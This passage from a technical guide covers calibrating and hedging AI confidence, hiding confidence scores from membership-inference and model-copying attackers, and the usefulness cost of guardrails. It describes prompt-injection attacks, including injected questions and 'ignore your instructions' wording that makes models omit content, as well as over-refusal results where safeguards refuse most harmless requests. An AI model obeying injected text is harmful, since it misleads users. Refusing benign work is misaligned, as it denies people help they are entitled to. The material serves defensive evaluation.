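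People also interpret the same phrase differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, account for this by describing each phrase with a spread of probabilities instead of one number. Their system, RALC, alters finished text and does not retrain the model that wrote it. It works in four steps:

1. It estimates the confidence of the original answer, from its wording, from token probabilities or from agreement among 20 answers.
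2. It corrects the average by Platt scaling, using answers already marked right or wrong.
3. It searches a prepared list of hedges for the five whose spread of interpretations is closest to the corrected estimate.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those hedges.

If the first two steps lower the confidence in a delivery date from 0.90 to 0.75, the customer might read "Your parcel will probably arrive on Thursday".

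Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on answers from five open models. With agreement as the signal, RALC cut the calibration error of the text by 50% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test), 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test) and 45% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). It did much better than asking the model to hedge, and it conveyed the estimate more reliably than a version that gave the rewriter the corrected distribution without suggested phrases.

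These reductions are large, but the "readers" that rated how confident each answer sounded were three small language models. The researchers checked these ratings against human ratings but did not test whether people made better decisions with the rewritten answers. The correction transferred to new subjects only because the answering models erred in the same direction on them. A correction fitted on subjects where a model is overconfident would worsen its errors on subjects where it is too cautious.

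The rewriter must change the certainty of a claim without changing the claim. "Your parcel should arrive later this week" is vaguer as well as less certain, because it leaves out the day. Yeh and colleagues used an entailment model to check for lost content. The shop can add a simpler check, in ordinary code, that every date, number and name in the original appears in the rewritten reply. Or it can avoid rewriting by adding a fixed sentence after the answer, such as "This date is quite likely but not confirmed."

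### Training the model to hedge

A developer who controls the model can train it to write the hedges itself. In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues have the model generate ten answers to each of several thousand questions. They measure the confidence in an answer as the share of the other answers that do not contradict it. A second model adds a hedge that matches this confidence, and the researchers retrain the original model on the hedged answers. The retrained model can then hedge in a single pass, without generating ten answers.

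Faithfulness here means the wording matches the model's consistency. On the researchers' scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

A hedge can faithfully reflect a model's uncertainty and still mislead. If a model gives the same false answer ten times out of ten, the method labels that answer "certain", and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can be confidently wrong. RALC instead fits its correction to how often answers are right.

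Faithful hedges can also be useless. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, 54% of the trained model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Such an answer might name a film's director and then say it is almost impossible that this person directed it. The low confidence was reasonable, since the model was right only about 22% of the time. But a reader who asked for a name learns more from "I don't know", and the scale's lowest phrases turn a hedged claim into a denial. Below some level of confidence, the application should decline to answer or delete the claim.

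*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. The first stage retrains a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, and rewards numbers that match the model's consistency. The model also predicts how well its numbers match, and training gives extra weight to good answers for which that prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model rewrites the finished text with hedges that fit the numbers, without changing the first model.

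The researchers tested this on ten datasets, using a revised faithfulness scale. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 after the first stage and scored 0.82 after the numbers were converted into words. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning brought the same model to 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger commercial model, scored 0.70 with a prompt meant to improve its hedging. Although the retrained Llama hedged better than Gemini, it answered only 41% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 78%.

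| Method | What it changes | What the hedge should match |
|---|---|---|
| RALC | Finished text | How often answers are right |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | The model | How consistent the model's answers are |
| Metacognitive feedback, stage 1 | The model | How consistent the model's answers are |
| Metacognitive feedback, stage 2 | Finished text | The numbers from stage 1 |

The shop rents its model, so it can use only the methods that change finished text. These methods are also easier to adjust. Liu and colleagues separated their stages partly so that a developer could change the style of the hedges for a new audience without retraining.

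Retraining can also aim to make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such method, CalibSFT. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the calibration error from 31 to 18 percentage points when the score was the average confidence of matching answers. That error is still large, so the shop would need to correct such a model's numbers too.

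### What readers do with uncertainty

A better-calibrated sentence helps only if people act on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Their own experiment was less encouraging. In it, 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or darker shading on less certain words.

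None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time with it, differences that could easily be due to chance. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

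The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately did not select them for quality. The experiment therefore tests the effect of displaying an old model's raw estimates, and better-calibrated ones might help more. The result is still a serious warning, because most designers would expect such a display to encourage caution, and it discouraged it.

Which messages are hedged also seems to matter. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people judged a model's moves in a puzzle. Hedged messages lowered the model's apparent confidence from 86 to 59 out of 100. People became better at telling right moves from wrong ones, but they accepted 74% of correct moves instead of 79%. In another group, of 42 people, the software added hedges when the model's measured uncertainty passed a threshold. These messages sounded about as unsure, at 57,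 but people's judgement did not improve in the same way, and they accepted only 60% of correct moves. The amount of hedging was similar, so the difference probably came from which messages were hedged.

Other experiments found that displayed confidence has a limited effect on decisions:

- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received no explanations rated confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.
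- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to its answer. The quality of its explanation mattered more.
- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw its two best candidate answers still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

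Removing or blurring a doubtful claim may work better than marking it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants then judged whether statements about each person were correct.

| Treatment of doubtful facts | Correct judgements | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 78% | 3.22 |
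| Highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing or blurring facts produced significantly more trust than highlighting them or leaving them alone. Both methods also led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting did. They led to more correct judgements than the untreated version too, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that either method helps people judge better than doing nothing. The conditions were also ideal, because people had labelled every fact in advance and the researchers corrected the vaguer versions by hand. A real detector would miss some errors, and the customer would then read them in an answer that looks cleaner and inspires more trust.

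The shop should therefore test a hedge on customers before adopting it, and count separately how often they reject right answers and wrong ones. If the hedge makes customers reject both equally often, it has only made the assistant less useful.

### Stated confidence is untrusted output too

When a model writes "I am 95% sure", it generates that number as text, like the rest of the reply. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that altering a prompt without changing its meaning can shift a model's stated confidence, and sometimes its answer. Common defences were mostly ineffective or made things worse. Some of the attacks resembled typing errors that ordinary users make.

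Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. But the number comes from the same process as the answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the number wrong. The application should treat the number as data, reject it if it falls outside the permitted range, and correct it using results from checked answers. A high number should never replace another check. For example, if the assistant reports 99% confidence that a customer deserves a refund, the server still has to look up the order.

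Token probabilities and agreement between answers are harder to fake with words, because the application measures them itself. But they also depend on the prompt, so a false delivery date in a retrieved record can make all ten answers agree on the wrong date.

### Naming the source instead

The application can often replace "probably" with the source of the information. For example, "The courier's record lists Thursday as the delivery date" needs no estimate of probability, and the customer knows whom to ask if the parcel does not arrive.

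Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, tested a way to make a model attribute claims from less trusted sources. The application ranks each part of the prompt by how trusted its source is, with the developers' instructions at the top and web pages at the bottom. The model first reduces the less trusted parts to plain facts, and the application labels each part before the model writes the answer. In one example, a document described the Sydney Opera House and only a web page mentioned guided tours. The answer included the tours but introduced them with "According to a web source". With Gemma 4 26B, an open model, the system raised the rate of such attributions from 0% to 92%.

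Naming the source lets a reader who knows the subject judge the claim, but it doesn't show how often that source is wrong. A calibrated hedge states how likely the claim is to be true without explaining why. When the shop has both, it can say that the courier's record gives Thursday and that the courier's forecasts are right about three times in four.

A model can also name the wrong source. The shop can prevent this by having ordinary code add the source from the retrieved record, as long as a check confirms that the record contains the claim. A claim that comes only from the model's training has no source to name, so the shop should label it as unconfirmed by its records.

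Readers also have to open the source for it to help them catch a mistake. In the untreated groups, participants used the links 56% of the time in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment and 58% in Do and Geyer's. These participants were paid volunteers whose task was to judge the answers. A customer waiting for a parcel would probably check less often, so attribution should supplement the application's own checks.

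### Withholding exact scores from attackers

The second purpose of dampening applies to services that release confidence scores. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an online guide called the AI Exchange, describes a control named "obscure confidence", in which the service omits the scores, rounds them, replaces them with broad ranges or adds random noise. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, drew on the same guide for a draft requirement to limit the specificity and precision of AI outputs.

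Exact confidence scores help an attacker with membership inference, which is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. Models are often more confident about examples they have seen, so a training record might score 0.9992 and a similar new one 0.96. Rounding to one decimal place turns both into 1.0, so the attacker can't use the scores to tell them apart.

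Scores also help an attacker copy a model by sending it many inputs and training another model on the replies. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but a score from 0 to 1 with four decimal places has 10,001 possible values and can reveal up to about 13.3 bits, including how close the input was to the point where the answer changes. Rounding to two decimal places reduces the maximum to 6.7 bits, and rounding to one reduces it to 3.5. The actual amounts are lower because most scores cluster around a few values.

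Dampening confidence with temperature scaling hides almost nothing, because an attacker who knows that *T* = 2 can square the odds and turn 0.75 back into 0.90. An attacker who doesn't know *T* can still compare scores, because scaling doesn't change their order. Rounding, by contrast, permanently discards information.

Adding noise to the score also hides information, but only if the attacker cannot average it away. If the service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces the noise to 0.005. The service can prevent this by calculating the noise from the query and a secret key, so that the same query always gets the same altered score.

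### What honest users lose

Developers use exact scores to decide which answers to accept. In the film-review test by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values. A developer who relied on those values and wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the model's labels, because the next threshold down rejected 23.6% but reached only 97.9% accuracy. With finer scores from the digit probabilities, rejecting 28.1% was enough. On 10,000 reviews, the coarse scores would send about 1,160 more to a person. A service that rounds its scores would create the same kind of gap.

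Hiding scores can also rule out some methods of detecting errors. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version of P(True) that requires log-probabilities from the model's API. According to Merdjanovska and colleagues, many developers have to rely on stated confidence or repeated answers because their provider does not return token probabilities. In their tests, averaging stated confidence over four answers did about as well as weighting the confidence digits by their probabilities, but cost four times as much.

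The two purposes can conflict, because a service that hides its scores from attackers may also hide them from the developer who needs them to express uncertainty accurately. OWASP makes an exception for uses where people need the number, such as medical decisions, and recommends releasing a score only as precise as the use requires. A company that runs its own model can avoid most of the conflict by sending exact scores to its server and only the finished wording to the customer's browser.

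### Attacks that need only the answer

An attacker can still learn a lot when a service returns no confidence scores. OWASP warns that an attacker can estimate the model's confidence by sending slightly different inputs and watching when the answer changes. Some membership inference attacks work with only the answer, and an attacker can train a copy of the model on answers alone.

A model that varies its replies also reveals its probabilities when asked the same question repeatedly. If it gives an answer 90% of the time, an attacker who asks 100 times can estimate that figure to within about 3 percentage points, and one who asks 900 times to within about 1 point. Hiding the score therefore forces the attacker to send hundreds of queries instead of one, which is a real obstacle if the service also limits how many queries each user can send. At one query a minute, 900 queries take 15 hours,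 during which the service may notice the pattern.

The amount of protection depends on the attack. OWASP estimates that membership inference can take a single query when the attacker has one person in mind, or many when they are searching a long list. Copying a model takes more queries as its inputs become more varied. A limit on queries does little against membership inference and much more against copying. OWASP also advises developers to test the reduction in risk on their own model instead of assuming it. An unusually high score is a weak sign of probing, so the service can record it for later review without blocking the answer.

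Calibrated hedges reveal some of this information again. A scale of nine phrases can reveal up to 3.2 bits, nearly as much as a score rounded to one decimal place. If that is too much, the shop can use three levels: a plain statement, "probably" and "we are not sure". These reveal at most 1.6 bits, and customers may find them easier to tell apart than "likely", "quite likely" and "very likely".

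## What enforcement costs in usefulness

Altering an output can deprive honest users of a fact they needed, the end of a reply or an exact score. Researchers measure this loss in different ways, so a developer cannot choose a method by comparing published percentages.

### One answer, four scores

In the printer case, the contractor received only one statement after redaction and a final check, which was that the printer stopped because the courier key had reached its daily limit. That answer would get very different scores on four measures from earlier studies.

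| Measure of utility | Used by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Responses left untouched | Tapwal and colleagues | 0%, because the text changed |
| Tasks completed | Verma and colleagues | 100%, because the contractor learns the cause |
| Quality according to a judge | Suleymanov and colleagues | Perhaps 8 out of 10 |
| Harmless facts preserved | Jeon and colleagues | 25%, or one fact in four |

The judge's score is a guess, but the others can be worked out from the text. The original reply contained four facts the contractor could safely know: why the printer stopped, who set the limit, when she set it and what her job is. Only the first remains after enforcement.

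The first measure counts removing a working key as a loss. The second leaves out everything the contractor didn't ask about, and the fourth weights the cause of the fault and the month of March equally. PRISM reportedly left 89.3% of outputs unchanged, while a rewriter preserved 63.3% of the harmless facts, but it would be a mistake to rank PRISM higher on the basis of those figures.

Two measures of usefulness can move in opposite directions on the same model. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on making models safer without retraining them. Some of the papers measured utility with multiple-choice questions and others with a model's ratings of open-ended answers. The study also tested eight methods, including SAGE, a prompt that makes the model assess whether a request is safe before answering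 it. With Mistral 7B, SAGE raised the average rating on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, from 8.2 to 9.1, but cut accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 56% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The refusal rate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rose from 9% to 100%, although the scoring looked for typical refusal phrases and may have counted some safety assessments as refusals.

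These methods change the prompt, the model's internal state or the choice of each token, whereas a shop would apply redaction or truncation to a finished reply. Si and colleagues left out repeated rewriting because it was too slow. They found that methods acting on token choice generally had little effect on utility, but we can't infer from this how redaction or truncation would affect it.

### Why most alarms can be false

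Suppose a service sends 100,000 responses, of which 100 are bad, and its check has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The check catches 95 of the bad responses and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Its precision is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%. In general,

correct alarms ÷ false alarms = (bad responses ÷ good responses) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The first factor depends on the traffic and the second on the check, so developers can use the second to compare checks before they know how common bad responses are. The second factor is 95 here, which is excellent, but there are 999 good responses for every bad one.

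Published checks often do much worse. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares models that screen for harmful content. WildGuard caught 89% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 7. Llama Guard 3 caught 66% and wrongly flagged 5%, a ratio of about 14. When harmful items are rare, a flag from Llama Guard 3 is therefore about twice as likely to be correct as one from WildGuard. General-purpose models averaged a ratio of 2.5.

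*HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from checking citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. This implies that a false citation is only about twice as likely to be flagged as a genuine one.

Whether a precision of 8.7% is acceptable depends on what the application does with flagged replies. Under the costs the shop settled on earlier, it should redact all 1,094 of them. If its software could only block replies, the shop would do slightly better to ignore the flags, because blocking becomes worthwhile at a precision of about 9%.

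A 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate may also be optimistic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guardrails on 13 datasets. Their false positive rates averaged 6% to 10%, and they missed 46% to 59% of the items they should have flagged. The datasets were mostly attacks and harmful requests, not model outputs, and phone numbers are easier to detect. Still, the results are a good reason for a shop to measure its own rates before relying on a supplier's.

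### Several checks on one response

Each additional check can flag good responses that the others pass. If three checks each have a 1% false positive rate and make their mistakes independently, the share of good responses that at least one of them touches is

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

In the example above, that is about 2,970 responses. If the three checks always flagged the same good responses, the share would stay at 1%, but checks that agree so closely may not catch many more bad responses than one check would.

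Adding up the effects of safeguards measured separately can understate the loss of usefulness when they run together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model, and tested them on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. When each safeguard ran alone, 60 of the requests were refused in at least one of the seven runs. That figure would have been 81 if the refusals had been independent. With all seven safeguards running together, 83 requests were refused, including 23 that had not been refused in any of the separate runs.

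The extra refusals arose because some of these safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, which affects what the others process. Checks that only read a finished reply should not interact this way, but a rewriter can, because the next check reads the rewritten text. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set four of the safeguards to block 1% of ordinary requests from a different collection. With one of the four added, the system refused 26% of the new requests, compared with 8% for the model alone. A false positive rate measured on one kind of request may poorly predict the rate on another.

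False alarms also accumulate over the steps of an agent's task. If a task has 20 steps and a check wrongly stops 1% of steps, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks at least once. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the effect on agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9% of the safe tasks. With a guardrail that had a false positive rate of 26.8%, it completed 45.2%. Giving that guardrail an image of the scene reduced its false positive rate to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%. In both cases, completion was almost exactly 61.9% multiplied by the share of tasks that the guardrail did not wrongly flag. These guardrails inspect instructions and plans, not written replies, but the same arithmetic would apply to any check that ends a task when it fires.

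### What a return on security spending leaves out

A company may prefer to express protection in money. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings, December 2025) does this for an assistant that used a small DeepSeek model to answer questions from 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. The paper tests five kinds of attack on the assistant and compares three defences.

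| Defence | What it did | Private data leaked (50 attempts) | Simulated loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | Kept the private records from the model | 0 | $18,966 | 9.83 |
| Presidio | Redacted retrieved records before the model read them | 0 | $134,425 | 5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Checked the finished response | 50 | $312,256 | 0.05 |

The return is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the defence. A return of 9.83 means each dollar spent prevented $9.83 of simulated losses.

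Moulton and colleagues estimated the chance that each attack would succeed as (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), which avoids a probability of exactly zero or one. For 50 leaks in 50 attempts, this gives 98%. They then simulated 10,000 attacks of each type and, for each success, drew a loss from a range based on published costs of data breaches. For private data, the range ran from $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 as the most likely value.

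The loss ranges and the $30,000 cost of each defence are assumptions. If access control cost $50,000 and Presidio still cost $30,000, access control's return would be about 5.9, slightly below Presidio's. The totals also cover only one attack of each type, so a company that expects ten of each would get ten times the return.

More seriously, the researchers did not test whether the assistant could still answer legitimate questions. They modelled access control by making the private records unavailable to everyone. The access control also stopped all 500 prompt injections, all of which had succeeded before. This may be partly because, according to its description, it can refuse or rewrite requests. A test with ordinary questions would have shown how many of those it also refused. Switching the assistant off for the same $30,000 would have prevented the entire loss and earned the highest possible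 return, 10.46.

In this test, Presidio processed the records before the model read them, so its 5.97 does not measure output redaction. Only NeMo Guardrails checked the output, and in the tested configuration it stopped none of the 50 leaks. This is weak evidence against output checks in general, since a simple pattern can match the fixed form of social security numbers.

The comparison does support keeping data out of the prompt when the task does not need it, since both successful defences did so.

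### Defences that drop legitimate text

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) pairs each of 288 attacks with a harmless version of the same task, a test that the return figures lack. It ran both sets on two very small Qwen3 models and scored utility by the share of expected words in the answer, with a penalty for refusing.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Utility on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
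| None | 37.5% | 0.361 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 43.8% | 0.335 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 4.2% | 0.361 |
| Several defences combined | 0% | 0.335 |

The filter stopped most attacks with no measured loss of utility. The markers lowered utility as much as the combined defences did, and more attacks succeeded with the markers than without them. But each utility score comes from only 48 harmless runs, and a correct answer would score badly if it used unexpected words. All of these defences act before the model writes anything, so the useful lesson for output checks is to measure attack success and utility together, rather than to rely on these scores.

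A harmless task can also look successful when part of its content is missing. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to detect this. In one example, the model must list every university named in a document where someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Most security tests would count the last two outcomes as equally good.

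The researchers inserted such questions into texts that models had to translate, edit or search. Undefended, Llama 3.1 8B answered the inserted question 49.1% of the time and left it out of its output 7.7% of the time. A defence called SecAlign reduced the answer rate to 0.7%, and another, DefensiveTokens, reduced it to 1.9%. The two defences would score almost the same on a security test, but the model left out the inserted text 26.1% of the time with SecAlign and 53.7% with DefensiveTokens. A translation can read well without the missing sentence, so the user may never notice.

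Some of this loss is avoidable. When Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further to preserve such text, omissions in editing tasks fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still answered fewer than 1% of the inserted questions.

These defences change how a model treats its input, so the omission happens inside the model and leaves no record. With an output check, the application has the text before and after the change, so it can log exactly what it removed and tell the reader that something is missing.

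Accuracy scores can also stay the same when a filter removes relevant material. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) used only harmless conversations to test four filters that protect an agent's stored memories from planted falsehoods. One filter withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, yet the agent's accuracy did not measurably fall. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only two gave any reason for suspicion, and 26 were relevant to the question. Most of the answers were unaffected because the agent had other memories to use. A phone-number filter has no such backup when it removes the only number in the reply.

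### Delay and computing cost

A check adds delay even if it never raises a false alarm. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system with a target of 100 milliseconds per decision. At least 90% of calls met this target at every load tested, but at 30 requests a second the slowest 1% missed it. An application that runs three such checks at once must wait for the slowest, so about 3% of its replies will be late at that load if delays are independent.

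A guardrail's average delay can hide its false alarms. Nearly all the guardrails tested on embodied agents slowed the agents down, but safe tasks took 9% less time with one guardrail than with none. It wrongly flagged 18% of those tasks, and the time probably fell because many of them ended early.

The amount of extra computation also varies widely. Running all four of Bhowmik's memory filters used 4.5% more tokens. Si and colleagues reported that a method called ROSE, which makes a second calculation for every token, increased the average time per response on Llama 2 7B from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

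Developers can save computing by sending every case to a small model first and only some to a larger one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested this on guardrails that decide whether a requested action is authorised. Putting a 9-billion-parameter model before a 27-billion-parameter one reduced output by about 880,000 tokens, or 25%, but the pair failed to approve 109 lawful requests that the larger model alone would have approved. At $10 per million output tokens, the saving is $8.80, or 8 cents for each lost approval, and few companies would refuse a legitimate customer for that amount. The $8.80 also excludes the cost of the roughly two million additional input tokens that the pair read.

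That evaluation counts every lawful request that is not approved as a loss of usefulness. This includes requests for which the reviewing model returned no usable decision, since the effect on the user is the same as a refusal. One configuration had 125 such failures.

### Notices and appeals

For most applications, a visible notice is worth the hint it gives an attacker. If the shop silently removes the courier's number from a reply, the customer may assume the courier has no phone. A notice such as "We removed a phone number that we could not match to your order" avoids this misunderstanding and reveals very little. A silent change makes more sense when the notice would disclose something sensitive, such as the existence of a medical record.

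Notices also let users appeal, and appeals need staff. Suppose the service with 1,094 alarms sends its 100,000 responses in a day. If one in ten affected users appeals and each case takes three minutes, an employee will spend about five and a half hours a day on appeals. The employee should compare the original reply with the order record and restore only what that customer may see. If appeals restored the text automatically, anyone could easily use one to get a stranger's number.

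The number of appeals is a poor estimate of the false positive rate, because many people will not bother to appeal and some who do will be wrong. The share of replies that a check blocks is also a poor estimate. *Persona Guardrail* points out that measuring the error rate requires examples with known answers or cases that people have judged independently.

Privacy rules may prevent employees from reading ordinary conversations to get those examples. Faulkner and colleagues tried training a separate model on public examples to predict which of a guardrail's decisions were wrong. Its rankings were useful, but to keep errors to 15%, the system could accept only 38% to 52% of the guardrail's decisions. Appeals are a partial alternative, because when a customer appeals, the service can ask for permission to read that one conversation.

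### False alarms that other people provoke

An outsider may be able to suppress information by deliberately triggering a check. In tests by Hermon and colleagues, false statements that the task was already complete led models to leave out the inserted passage 18.5% of the time. Commands to ignore their instructions raised this to between 28% and 30%. Someone who wants a bad review left out of a summary could therefore try adding such wording to the review.

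Output checks have a similar weakness. If the shop blocks any reply that contains something resembling a secret key, a dishonest seller could put a fake key in a product's safety warning, and the assistant could not quote the warning. If the shop redacted only the fake key, customers could still read the rest. The shop can also count alarms by the source of the text, which would quickly show that one product page was causing most of them.

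### Testing the whole system

A useful test runs clean tasks from the application's own traffic with and without the checks, keeping everything else the same. In an earlier version of the memory study, Bhowmik attributed a 4.4-point fall in accuracy to a filter, but 2.9 points came from using a different model to answer the questions. Even filters that never fired appeared to change accuracy on one conversation by up to 9 points, because the agent stored slightly different memories each time. Testers should therefore repeat each run and include a dummy check that changes nothing, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

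For checks that only edit finished text, developers can remove this variation by saving the model's replies once and applying every version of the checks to them. If a check can trigger a new reply or stop an agent, developers have to run the whole task again.

The test should record false alarms, missed problems, completed tasks, lost facts and delay separately. It also needs enough cases, because a check that raises no false alarms on 100 clean replies could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 3%. About 300 clean replies without a false alarm would show that the rate is probably below 1%.

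Testers should then calculate the error rates for each group of users, such as speakers of different languages or people whose names were rare in the recogniser's training data. An overall false positive rate of 1% could be 0.5% for nine tenths of users and 5.5% for the rest. Each group needs a few hundred test cases of its own, because a general sample would include too few from small groups.

Test attacks should adapt to the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one safeguard let through 3% of attacks from a program that recombined fixed sentences. A second program, which rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search effort. Testers should also try to provoke false alarms, and developers should check whether their monitoring reveals the attempt.

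Finally, developers should repeat the test with each check removed in turn, to see what it contributes. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, by Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, proposes a statistical method for estimating what each guardrail contributes and how guardrails interact. The method was designed for instructions in a prompt, but the number of combinations grows just as fast with output checks. Ten checks have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing them all on 1,000 replies would take over a million runs. Removing one check at a time needs only twelve versions, including one with every check and one with none. If removing a check makes no difference, developers should also try removing it together with any check that does a similar job, because each can appear useless while the other is still there.
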